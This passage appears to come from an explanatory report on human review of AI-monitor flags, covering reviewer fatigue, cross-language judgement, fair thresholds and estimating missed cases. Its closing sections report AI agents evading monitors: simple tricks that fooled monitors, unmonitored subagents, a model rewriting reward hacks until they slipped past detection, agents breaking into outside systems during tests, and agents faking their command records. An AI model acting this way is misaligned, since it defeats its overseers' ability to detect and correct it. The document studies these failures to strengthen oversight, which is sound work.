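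Grouping duplicates reduces reviewers' load without leaving anything unread. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) lists grouping near-identical content among platforms' main ways of saving reviewers' time, but does not measure the benefit. Grouping should suit agents well, since many copies of one model may trigger the same flag for the same reason. It also multiplies mistakes, because one wrong decision applies to the whole group. Users can have different motives for sending the same words. If 200 people paste a prompt circulating online, a few may want the forbidden answer while most are curious about the trick. The reviewer can classify the prompt once, but should look at the surrounding conversation before banning anyone.

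### Adding real cases to the queue

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect, so a company might add known real cases to the queue. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe's group tried to reduce the effect in several ways, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. The only method that helped people detect more rare targets was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, then return to the ordinary task without feedback. This also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise describes the effect as hard to reduce.

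Short bursts also take less time than changing the whole queue. In the running example, the company would have to add 160 planted cases to the 1,090 flags to raise the share of real cases from 8% to 20%. To reach 50%, it would have to add 910, and reviewers would spend nearly half their time on cases the company had already solved. A burst at the start of a shift needs only 20 cases, half of them real.

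The bursts work by making reviewers more willing to confirm flags, so they suit a team that confirms too few, given the relative harm of misses and false positives. They would do harm before decisions on police referrals, where a false positive is the worse error. Reviewers may also overestimate probabilities for a while after a burst, so the company should check their recorded estimates against the real queue.

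Feedback on planted cases needs care for the same reason. Showing a reviewer the answer after each case may make her stricter when nearly all the cases in the queue are harmless. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of this kind from summaries given after a block of cases, although all the evidence on summaries came from one publication. A weekly summary that covers both missed cases and false alarms is probably safer.

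### Breaks, rotation and distressing material

Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined more than 170,000 mammograms read by seven people. After a break of over an hour, readers called back slightly more women for further tests in their first ten cases than in the next ten. Breaks may affect how readily people call for further checks, but the call-back rate alone does not show whether the readers found more cancers. The laboratory studies of attention and concern for reviewers' welfare are stronger reasons for regular breaks in flag review.

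Rotating reviewers between kinds of material limits how long anyone spends on the worst of it, but reviewers can carry their criterion from one queue to the next. In the skin-lesion study, people who had just judged a block with few real cases, with feedback, applied a stricter criterion in the next block. Similarly, a reviewer who moves from a spam queue where half the flags are real to a queue of violent threats where 2% are real may bring the wrong expectations. A few known cases from the new queue would help her adjust.

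Reading threats and abuse all day can also harm the reviewer. Content moderators suffer from burnout, anxiety and in some cases post-traumatic stress, according to research summarised in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Software that blurs images or turns them grey has improved moderators' mood without reducing their accuracy, and one version let them uncover the parts they needed to see. Pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions in a study of car-accident footage, but cute and relaxing pictures did not help people moderating abusive text.

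Park and colleagues tested a similar protection for text. Eighty people moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. Some saw the original comments, while others saw versions that hid the target group, softened the insults or did both. One group could click to see the original. The changes did not reduce fatigue or negative emotion, although participants said in interviews that they felt protected. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and people who saw softened insults caught slightly more of the hateful comments. The study lasted one session, so it can't show whether the protection would help someone who does this work for years.

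Softening is riskier for threats than for insults because participants rated the softened comments as less severe, and the exact words of a threat are often the main evidence of intent. A company that uses such software should require reviewers to open the original before deciding. It can also offer reviewers counselling and group therapy, and screen job applicants for suitability, as some platforms do. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* lists these measures but gives no evidence of how well they work.

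### Signs of overload

A company can check its own records for signs of reviewer overload. Reviewers may spend less time on each case, dismiss more flags (or approve more of an agent's proposed actions), and miss more planted cases late in the shift. The invented figures below show all three signs.

| | First two hours | Last two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Median reading time | 6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
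| Flags dismissed | 88% | 92% |
| Planted real cases caught | 41 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Planted harmless cases confirmed | 3 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

Shorter reading times prove little by themselves, since the mammogram readers also got faster during a batch and their accuracy improved. A rise in dismissals may only mean that the easy cases came last, which is another reason to shuffle the queue. The planted cases are better evidence. The catch rate on them falls from 82% to 58%, while reviewers wrongly confirm about as many harmless cases as before. By the formulas in the previous section, *d*′ drops from about 2.5 to 2.0 and the criterion rises from about +0.3 to +0.8, so these reviewers have become less accurate and stricter about what they confirm.

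Reminding the reviewers of the harm a miss can cause might correct the criterion, but it would not restore their attention. The company should shorten the shift or lower the cap, and have rested reviewers reread the flags that the team dismissed in the last two hours.

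## Differences of language and culture

Even a rested, well-calibrated reviewer can misjudge a conversation in a language she reads badly or not at all. The monitor may work less well in that language and flag the wrong conversations. A translation may lose an idiom, a joke or a threat. The reviewer may misread politeness, indirectness or strong emotion. Communities also differ on what is deceptive or harmful, so two people who understand every word can still disagree. A company's records list all four problems as wrong decisions, although each needs a different remedy.

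### One Spanish sentence

Suppose the man in the councillor case, who is about to lose his home, writes to the chatbot in Spanish. He asks for help with a letter to the councillor and adds, *Dile que esto no se va a quedar así*, literally "Tell her that this is not going to stay like this." Spanish speakers use the phrase much as English speakers use "this isn't over". He may mean that he will sue, complain to a newspaper or take revenge.

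A monitor trained mostly on English may have learned that "this isn't over" sometimes accompanies a threat. If its training data included few examples of the equivalent Spanish phrase, which contains no violent word, it may score a threatening message far too low, and no reviewer will read it.

If the monitor flags the message, the company may translate it for a reviewer who reads only English. A word-for-word translation sounds like a remark about the state of the building. A freer one, such as "She won't get away with this", adds an accusation and sounds more menacing. Both translations remove an ambiguity in the Spanish.

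Even with a good translation, the reviewer may misread the message's vagueness because she judges it by how people around her express anger. She might dismiss the message because it names no act, or suspect violence because she thinks a man who only meant to complain would have said what his complaint was.

Two Spanish speakers could agree that he wanted to worry the councillor and still disagree about whether he broke the rules. Someone from a town where criminals have used similar words to warn officials may call it intimidation, while someone from a quieter place may consider it an ordinary thing to tell a politician. Knowing Spanish better would not settle this, so the company has to decide what its rule covers.

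The reviewer should not give the sentence much weight in any case. The man's question about which door the councillor leaves by is easier to translate and is better evidence of what he plans to do.

### Finding which error occurred

A company can find the most common error in a language by having different people judge the same cases.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The monitor's decisions and those of native-language reviewers who read the originals | The monitor works badly in this language |
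| Outside reviewers with a machine translation and outside reviewers with a professional one | The machine translation loses meaning |
| Outside reviewers with a professional translation and native-language reviewers with the original | Outsiders misread the manner of speaking |
| Native-language reviewers from different communities | People disagree about what is deceptive or harmful |

Each reviewer should see only one version of a case (the original, a professional translation or a machine translation), and the set should include conversations that the monitor did not flag. Suppose native-language reviewers confirm 40 cases, and outside reviewers confirm 38 of these with a professional translation but only 20 with a machine translation. The company should then spend on translation for that language before it hires a cultural adviser.

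### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

The best-documented failure of this kind is in social media moderation. In September 2022 the consultancy BSR published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, an independent review that Meta commissioned. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew.

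Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which explains much of the difference. The Arabic classifier probably also made more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic. BSR pointed out that human reviewers had labelled its training data and that some of them may not have understood the dialect, in which case the classifier would have learned their errors. Meta had not routed Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect. BSR found several unintentional biases but no intentional bias.

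Meta later said it had built a Hebrew classifier and begun routing Arabic posts by dialect. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, that Meta was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. The newspaper also reported that Meta normally hid a comment when its software was 80% certain it was hostile, but had lowered that threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If those scores were true probabilities, the 80% threshold would mean that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing a hostile one. At 25%, a miss would be three times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment, a twelvefold change in the relative weight of the two errors.

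Meta has since relaxed some of its rules. In 2024 its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, criticised the near-total ban on using the Arabic word *shaheed* for people whom Meta classes as dangerous. The word is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents or as victims of violence. Meta narrowed the ban that year. In January 2025 it announced that it would require higher confidence before its software removed posts, and that the software would concentrate on serious violations. This should reduce wrongful removals and increase missed violations, but Meta gave no error rates for Arabic or Hebrew in the announcement. Reports required under European rules, which the next section covers, would not include them either, because neither is an official EU language.

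A translation error led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian construction worker in 2017. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer and written "good morning" in Arabic. According to The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017), Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police released him after several hours. Machine translation is much better now, but a company that refers users to the police based on a translation can make the same mistake unless someone reads the original first.

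### Lies across cultures

Psychologists have tested whether people are worse at detecting lies told by foreigners. For *International Deception*, Bond and Atoum (2000) filmed Americans, Jordanians and Indians lying and telling the truth, then showed the recordings to people from the same countries. Viewers could tell lies from truths across cultures, even when they shared no language with the speaker. In a 1990 experiment by Bond's group, viewers could not detect lies across cultures.

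George and Robb (2021), in *Comparing Australians’ and Americans’ Abilities to Detect Deception across Cultures*, suggest that sound helps explain the difference, because the 1990 recordings were silent. Of the five earlier studies they count, four found that people could detect lies across cultures. In one study, Americans judged other Americans better than they judged Jordanians, but in a later one they judged Spaniards and Indians better than their own compatriots. In George and Robb's own experiment, Australians and Americans detected each other's lies about as well as those of their own group. They did better with full video than with text, and most reviewers of AI flags have only text.

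"Detecting" lies in these studies usually means doing slightly better than chance. Foreign and local reviewers will both do badly on impressions alone, so the studies give no reason to expect the foreign reviewer to do much worse.

Written lies are closer to what a reviewer handles. Taylor, Larner and colleagues (2017) studied them in *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others*. They recruited 320 people in north-west England, 80 each from Black African, South Asian, White European and White British backgrounds. Each person wrote one true and one false statement in English, about either an experience or an opinion, and software counted certain kinds of words in the statements.

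Earlier research, mostly on Western students, had found that liars say "I" less often. Taylor and colleagues found the same change among White British writers who lied about an experience, but Black African writers used "I" more when they did so. Details about people and physical surroundings also changed in different directions across the groups. These differences disappeared when participants lied about opinions.

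The effects were small. The correlations between group and change in wording ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25 for lies about experiences, so a person's group accounts for only about 2% to 6% of the variation. Taylor and colleagues warn that an interviewer would find such changes hard to notice and that their broad groups hide many differences. These findings support dropping the general rule about "I", which some police forces use to analyse statements, and not replacing it with a separate rule for each ethnic group.

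Indirect speech can also mislead reviewers. Tabata and Vrij (2023), in *The relationship between Japanese adults’ age and self-reported verbal strategies when lying*, asked 153 Japanese adults how they make their lies convincing. Eleven of the 13 strategies matched those in earlier studies from cultures where people tend to speak more directly. The other two were adding irrelevant details and making ambiguous statements. But honest people also make ambiguous statements, often to be polite, and the study did not measure how frequently they do so. A reviewer who treats vagueness as a sign of lying will therefore suspect many honest people who are being polite.

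Checkable content seems to be a more reliable cue to deception than the speaker's manner. *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception* (2023) compared South Asian speakers in their first and second languages with British speakers in forensic interviews. Truth-tellers gave an average of about 67 details of events and liars about 24, and the average did not differ significantly between the three language groups. The gap between truth-tellers and liars is unusually large, and typed messages to a chatbot may contain far fewer details than an interview. Even so, the result supports the earlier advice to compare claims with records and ignore impressions of sincerity.

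### Judging second-language speakers

People tend to believe native speakers more readily. Da Silva and Leach (2013), in *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers*, showed 51 students videos of 30 people who lied or told the truth about a transgression. The students tended to judge native English speakers truthful and second-language speakers deceptive. Wylie, Pena and Miller (2022), in *Observers' accuracy in detecting deception in non-native speakers versus native speakers*, reviewed 11 studies and found the same two biases in most of them. Observers could tell non-native speakers' lies from truths better than chance in only four samples.

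Researchers disagree about whether weak English makes lies harder to detect. Solodukhin had 132 observers judge 56 speakers at four levels of English and found that accuracy was lowest for beginners. Evans and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Palo Alto University, found that observers were most accurate for the least proficient speakers. But in both studies, observers were less inclined to believe the least proficient speakers than native ones. The evidence that proficiency affects how readily observers believe a speaker is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it affects how well they tell lies from truths.

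Reading instead of listening may reduce some of this bias, because part of it seems to come from hearing the speaker. In a mock border-control experiment in England, observers who heard the interviews distinguished lies from truths better when the speakers were native. Observers who read transcripts showed no significant difference, though the transcript groups had only 32 people in total.

Studies of accent have found mixed effects. *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict* found that native Hebrew speakers rated a Palestinian delegate as less competent and less warm, and thought less of his proposal, when he had a heavy Arabic accent. But *Effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, which repeated an earlier British experiment, found that a Polish accent had no effect on whether listeners believed a statement. *Does Foreign-Accented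 Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) found that hearing a statement twice made people believe it more, by about the same amount for foreign and native accents.

Reviewers of chats can't hear an accent, but they can see grammatical mistakes and odd word choices. It is an open question whether these make reviewers more suspicious. A company could test this by planting the same case in both fluent and faulty English and comparing how often reviewers confirm the flag on each version.

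### What people in different countries find harmful

People who understand a message perfectly can still disagree about whether it is harmful. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive English social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

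Majorities in different regions sometimes disagreed about whether a comment was offensive. A comment that blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes was offensive to most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not to most in the other four regions. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexuality.

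However, most of the disagreement was between individuals. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 across regions, so two people from the same region agreed only slightly more than two people from different regions. Davani and colleagues had deliberately chosen many disputed comments, which lowers all these figures. When they grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, agreement within one group was 0.18, higher than within any region.

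Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said about 6% of the time that they did not understand a comment, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. All raters had said their English was good. Some people with less exposure to American slang may have guessed instead of admitting they were unsure, so a company should not rely on reviewers to report what they do not understand.

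Other studies find sizeable differences between countries. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compared raters in five English-speaking countries. All five countries agreed on only 56% of posts, and the two that differed most disagreed on 26%. Every post was in English, so translation cannot explain these differences.

The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is closer to AI review because people rated the safety of conversations with a chatbot. Raters in the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations 60 to 70 times in total. With only three ratings, a two-to-one split could easily be chance. Even with 30 raters per country, the difference would not be statistically significant if 60% in one country and 40% in the other called a conversation unsafe, so researchers have to combine many conversations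 to see clear differences between countries. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to AI-generated images, with 637 raters from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity.

A company cannot derive its rules from such ratings. Davani and colleagues caution that if a group is more likely to call something offensive, it does not follow that moderation policy should differ for that group, and they do not treat any group's labels as more correct. The ratings are more useful for finding rules that reviewers interpret differently.

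Views of deception also differ between cultures. George and Robb list research in which Chinese participants viewed lying out of modesty more favourably than Americans did, and people in Kyrgyzstan accepted deceptive negotiating tactics more readily than Israelis did. These group averages may help a company write clear rules about flattery or bargaining, but they can't show whether a particular user lied.

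### Text written by models

Research on human liars does not show how a model behaves when it deceives. Stress or upbringing may change people's wording when they lie, but a model's wording in Japanese or Arabic depends on its training. A reviewer should apply the same four tests for model deception in every language, starting with whether the statement is false or misleading.

Translation can mislead a reviewer. Suppose a shop's assistant tells a Japanese customer that a refund would be *muzukashii* ("difficult"), a common polite way to refuse. A reviewer who reads only the translation may think the assistant gave the customer false hope and call the reply deceptive, while a Japanese reviewer would see a plain refusal.

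Detectors of AI-written text show how language can affect a monitor's false positives. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors misclassified 61% of these essays as AI-written, but made far fewer mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

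Many of those detectors measured how predictable the wording was, since language models tend to choose likely words. People with a limited vocabulary also write predictably. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

Newer detectors can avoid bias against non-native writers. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, trained detectors on essays from a graduate admissions test and found no such bias. Pangram's developers also reported none in 2024, although they were testing their own product. Results from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current detectors, and results from one kind of essay may not hold for other writing.

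Even a detector with equal error rates on unaided writing by native and non-native writers may flag text that a model has only polished, as Pangram did with the academic abstracts described earlier. If non-native writers use AI more often to correct their English, the detector will flag more of them for something their university may allow.

### One threshold, two languages

A company can apply the same rules and have the same error rates in two languages and still treat their speakers differently. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 cases in each language. In both, she confirms 80% of real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless ones, but real cases make up 10% of the queue in one language and 2% in the other.

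| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless cases | 900 | 980 |
| Real cases confirmed | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless cases confirmed | 45 | 49 |
| Precision | 64% | about 25% |

A harmless user runs the same 5% risk in either language. But among the people the company acts against, about a third are innocent in the first language and three-quarters in the second. With *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the odds that a confirmed case is real are:

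odds = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *t* / *f*

If *t* and *f* are the same in both languages, the odds differ exactly when the base rates differ. Error rates and precision can therefore both be equal across the languages only if the base rates are equal or the reviewer never confirms a harmless case. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

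The company could raise the precision in the second language to 64% by requiring more evidence there. If the reviewer's ability to tell cases apart stayed the same (a *d*′ of about 2.5), she would then confirm about 0.5% of harmless cases and about 48% of real ones. About five harmless users would face a measure instead of 49. But she would miss ten of the 20 real cases instead of four, so potential victims would be less safe than in the first language.

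### Common or separate thresholds

One argument for a common threshold is that if the harm from a false positive and the harm from a miss don't vary by language, the company should act at the same probability in every language. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, showed that a single threshold for everyone gives the best overall result, as long as the probabilities are accurate for each group.

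If a monitor's score of 0.9 means a 60% chance of misuse in English but 20% in Swahili, using the same cut-off score for both languages applies two different standards. To apply the same probability threshold in both, the company needs a separate cut-off score for each. This corrects for a difference in the monitor's scoring and does not favour speakers of either language.

Others argue for thresholds that make error rates equal across groups, because a harmless person cares about the risk of wrongful action, not the system's overall precision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to choose separate thresholds that give each group the same true-positive rate. A company that does this may have to act on weaker evidence in one language than in another, which is hard to justify to the person it bans.

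Changing the threshold cannot make up for a monitor that is poor at distinguishing real cases from harmless ones. Suppose *d*′ is 2.5 in English but 1.5 in another language. If the monitor flags 5% of harmless cases in both, it catches 80% of real cases in English and about 44% in the other language. To catch 80% in the other language, it would have to flag about 25% of harmless cases. The company could equalize the two languages by making English worse, but that would benefit nobody. Better training data for the weaker language would help more than any new threshold.

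An accurate probability depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are in each language. Suppose a user sends messages that are 40 times as common in real cases as in harmless ones. The probability that the case is real is about 82% if the base rate in the user's language is 10%, and about 45% if it is 2%. With the earlier costs, a referral was better than a ban when this probability was above 79%, so the company would refer a user of the first language but only ban a user of the second for the same conduct.

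The difference in base rates may be an error. A company that searches harder in one language finds more cases there, which can make that language seem more dangerous and justify still more searching. There is a good case for using one base rate for everyone in police referrals. With a shared rate of 6%, both users would have a probability of about 72%, and the company would refer neither. If the measured rates are right, a shared rate makes the estimate too low for one group and too high for the other. But two people who did the same thing receive the same treatment.

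### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can correct | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Native-language reviewers | Translation errors and misreadings of manner | Scarce in small languages; dialects differ |
| The original beside the translation | Translation errors that someone notices | Little use if nobody on the team can read the original |
| Cultural advisers | Misreadings, unclear rules | Slow; no adviser represents a whole community |
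| Error rates for each language | None directly, but it shows where the others are needed | Too few cases in most languages |

Native-language reviewers are the strongest remedy for serious cases because they remove the need for translation. BSR's review shows that the company has to match reviewers to dialects as well as languages. Reviewers who read a language only moderately well may dismiss too many flags. In *The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection*, 284 students watched the videos from Da Silva and Leach's study, and those with weaker English were more likely to believe the speakers.

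People who share a speaker's language can still be poor at detecting lies. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (Dando, Sandham and colleagues, 2024), 217 native Arabic speakers judged either a truthful or a deceptive interview in Arabic. They were right 66% of the time overall and 79% of the time for the truthful interview. If the groups judging each interview were about the same size, accuracy for the deceptive one was only about 53%. Native-speaking reviewers may therefore be better at clearing honest users than at catching deceptive ones, but this is weak evidence because the study used only one interview of each kind.

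Showing the original beside the translation is easy, but a reviewer who reads only English cannot use it without help. Software can provide two independent translations and mark the places where they differ. In the Spanish example, a reviewer who saw both "this is not going to stay like this" and "she won't get away with this" would know to ask someone who speaks Spanish.

Advisers can write short notes on idioms, slang and local disputes so that reviewers do not have to ask about every case. There is some evidence that such context helps. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was in African American English. A company should check that its notes do not also lead reviewers to excuse real threats.

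Measuring error rates by language is the only way to learn whether the other remedies work, but small samples make the estimates very imprecise. In the running example, a language with 2% of the traffic would produce about 22 flags, two of them real. Planted cases help, but a reviewer who correctly clears all 60 harmless ones could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 5%. Native speakers should write the planted cases from scratch, because threats translated from English may lack the idioms that cause errors.

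The company can also combine a small language's results with the overall average. Suppose reviewers catch 6 of 10 planted cases in one language and 80% across all languages. If the company gives the average the weight of 20 cases, its estimate for that language is:

(6 + 20 × 0.8) / (10 + 20) = 73%

This keeps the company from overreacting to ten cases, but it can also hide a language in which reviewers really catch only 60%. The company should report the raw count beside the estimate and test further after a poor result before attributing it to chance.

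### Nationality as evidence

*Cut From the Same Cloth* gives reviewers a reason to be cautious about treating a user's nationality as a clue to deception. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Does Culture Shape Our Underlying Tendencies Toward Dishonesty?*, it tested more than 2,000 people in five countries and found similar levels of dishonesty in all of them, although other people had predicted differences. But *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016), a study of 23 countries, found that young people cheated more in a dice game in countries where corruption and tax evasion were more common.

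Even a real difference between group averages would be almost useless for judging a single case. If misuse were 1.2 times as common among users from one country, that would raise the probability that a flag is real in the running example from about 8% to about 10%. The user's question about the councillor's door, which the reviewer thought four times as common in real cases, would raise it to about 26%. Using nationality would improve the estimate only slightly, and it would count against every harmless user from that country whom a monitor flagged.

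Researchers have begun to look beyond country averages. *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods* also measured each participant's own cultural values. Reviewers cannot give users a questionnaire, but they can base their judgment on what each user wrote.

A company may need to know a user's language to find the right reviewer, and the user's location to know which police force and laws apply. It can withhold both from the reviewer until she has recorded her probability estimate, unless the conversation makes no sense without them. To check whether nationality still affects her judgement, the company can plant harmless cases in two versions that differ only in the user's country. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of harmless cases wrongly confirmed would take about 430 cases in each version, so the company would have to pool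 results from many reviewers.

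## Finding the errors that review leaves behind

In the running example, the monitor misses 10 real cases, and the reviewer dismisses 18 more and acts against 50 harmless users. A real company would not know these numbers. Its records would show 122 confirmed flags and 968 dismissals, but not which of them were wrong. It would have to search for the errors, and every search method finds some kinds of error more easily than others.

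### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

The simplest way to look for missed cases is to read a random sample of the conversations the monitor did not flag. In the example, about 999,000 conversations were not flagged, and 10 of them are real cases. A sample of 3,000 would contain 0.03 real cases on average, so reviewers would almost certainly find none.

The company would learn very little from a sample with no real cases. If a share *r* of the conversations are real cases, the chance that *n* random ones include none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the upper limit on *r* with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three. For a sample of 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 missed cases. If the monitor had missed 900 cases instead of 10, a sample of that size would still include none of them about one time in 15.

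Readers' mistakes can also overwhelm the result. If they wrongly confirm one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, they will report three false cases among the 3,000 they read, and the company will conclude that the monitor missed 1,000. Several people should check each apparent case independently before the company counts it. The company also has to justify reading the private conversations of 3,000 people whom nobody suspects of anything.

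The monitor's scores can make the sample more productive. Reviewers read a large share of the conversations that scored just below the review threshold and a small share of the rest, then multiply each real case they find by the number of conversations it represents. Suppose six of the ten missed cases scored just below the threshold:

| Score | Conversations | Real cases | Conversations read | Each one represents |
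|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 6 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Lower | 989,000 | 4 | 500 | about 2,000 |

Reviewers still read 3,000 conversations but now find 1.5 real cases on average, 50 times as many as before. They would almost certainly not find any of the four low-scoring cases, so a typical estimate would be about six missed cases when the true number is ten. If they did find one of the four, the estimate would rise by about 2,000. If they found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit for the lower band at about 5,900 cases.

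The company should therefore report the two bands separately. Many misses near the threshold suggest that the threshold is too high. A miss with a very low score, like the Spanish threat in the previous section, suggests that the monitor doesn't recognise that kind of case at all, so lowering the threshold slightly would not catch it.

### Rereading the dismissals

Of the reviewer's 968 dismissals, 18 (about 2%) are real cases. A second reader who rereads 200 of the dismissals will see about four real cases. If she has the same error rates as the first, she will judge about three of those four to be real, along with about ten harmless cases. A company that counted all 13 as real would estimate 62 missed cases instead of 18.

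If the company knows her rates from planted cases, it can correct for them. With *s* for the share of real cases she confirms and *f* for the share of harmless ones:

true share = (share she confirmed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (6.4% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1.9%

That gives about 18 cases, which is right. But chance could easily change her count from 13 to 10 or 16, and the corrected estimate would then be 0 or 39. The formula also assumes she finds these cases no harder than others, although one reviewer has already misjudged them. Asking a small panel to settle the 13 disputed cases is more reliable than correcting the total.

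### Planted cases from start to finish

Earlier sections described using planted cases to test reviewers. A company can also plant cases in the traffic that the monitor is supposed to read, and record the stage at which it misses each one. Because it knows how many it planted, it can count how many of them it missed. The figures here are invented.

| Stage | Planted attacks left, of 100 | Share kept at this stage |
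|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 95 | 95% |
| The monitor flags it | 85 | 89% |
| Automatic filters pass the flag to a person | 60 | 71% |
| The reviewer escalates it | 48 | 80% |

A company that published only the monitor's catch rate would report 89%, although fewer than half of the attacks were escalated. With 100 planted attacks, the true share that the whole system escalates could be from about 38% to 58%.

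GovAI criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing only fragments of such a table. Both companies test the monitoring of their internal agents with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful acts that a misaligned model might commit. Anthropic reports how many its monitors flag but not how many reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Neither company publishes how often its human reviewers escalate the synthetic attacks that reach them, so outsiders cannot fill in the last row. GovAI recommends that companies:

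1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review;
3. report the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

Later disclosures have mostly concerned the first two rows of the table. Charnock and colleagues, writing in September 2026, cite catch rates above 80% for Anthropic's monitors and OpenAI's statement that its monitoring leaves less than 0.1% of traffic uncovered. They also report that Anthropic sometimes updates its filters without checking how many real cases the new version loses. In a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, METR found that simple tricks could fool the monitors even when the monitors' instructions warned of the attack,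 and that the monitoring missed the work of subagents (agents started by another agent). METR does not mention testing escalation or human review.

OpenAI's coverage figure shows why GovAI wants a separate number for each type of deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on such tests, so they could not flag the attack. A company can monitor 99.9% of its traffic and still miss the part where an attack is most likely. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

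The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow, because people write planted cases about dangers they have already imagined. Charnock and colleagues describe a test of the monitor that Anthropic uses during training. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to earn a high score without doing the task properly. When a model could read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite each detected hack several times, about 40% of the tested hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the rewriting test unrealistically hard. How often the monitor would catch a real attack depends on how much the attacker knows about it.

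Real agents have also done things a test writer might not have thought of. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents learned to fake the records of their own commands, and investigators found these techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they read. They also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. A planted transcript with a complete and accurate record would have been easier to judge than one with faked or missing records.

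### Second monitors and later incidents

A second monitor can help a company estimate how many cases the first one missed. Suppose the first monitor finds 90 real cases and the second finds 70, including 63 that the first also found. The second monitor has found 70% of the first one's cases. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the second has probably found about 70% of all cases too, so there are about 70 / 0.7 = 100 in total, and the first monitor missed about ten.

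Monitors built on similar models tend to miss the same cases. If 68 of the second monitor's 70 cases were also on the first one's list, the same calculation would give a total of about 93, and the first monitor would seem to have missed three cases instead of ten. The second monitor should therefore use different evidence, not just a different model. OpenAI's alignment blog describes one such method, in which a reasoning model studies how users react, because people often show that an answer did not help them even when they are unaware that anything is wrong. This could reveal deception that reads convincingly. It would help much less with detecting misuse, because a fraudster who gets good help has nothing to complain about.

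Later incidents sometimes expose a gap that no sample or second monitor would have found. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access. Anthropic later said that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. A more careful reading of the original 141,000 would not have found this incident, because it was not among them.

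Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for closer review. Few companies could afford to look for missed cases on this scale, and Anthropic did it only after an accidental find.

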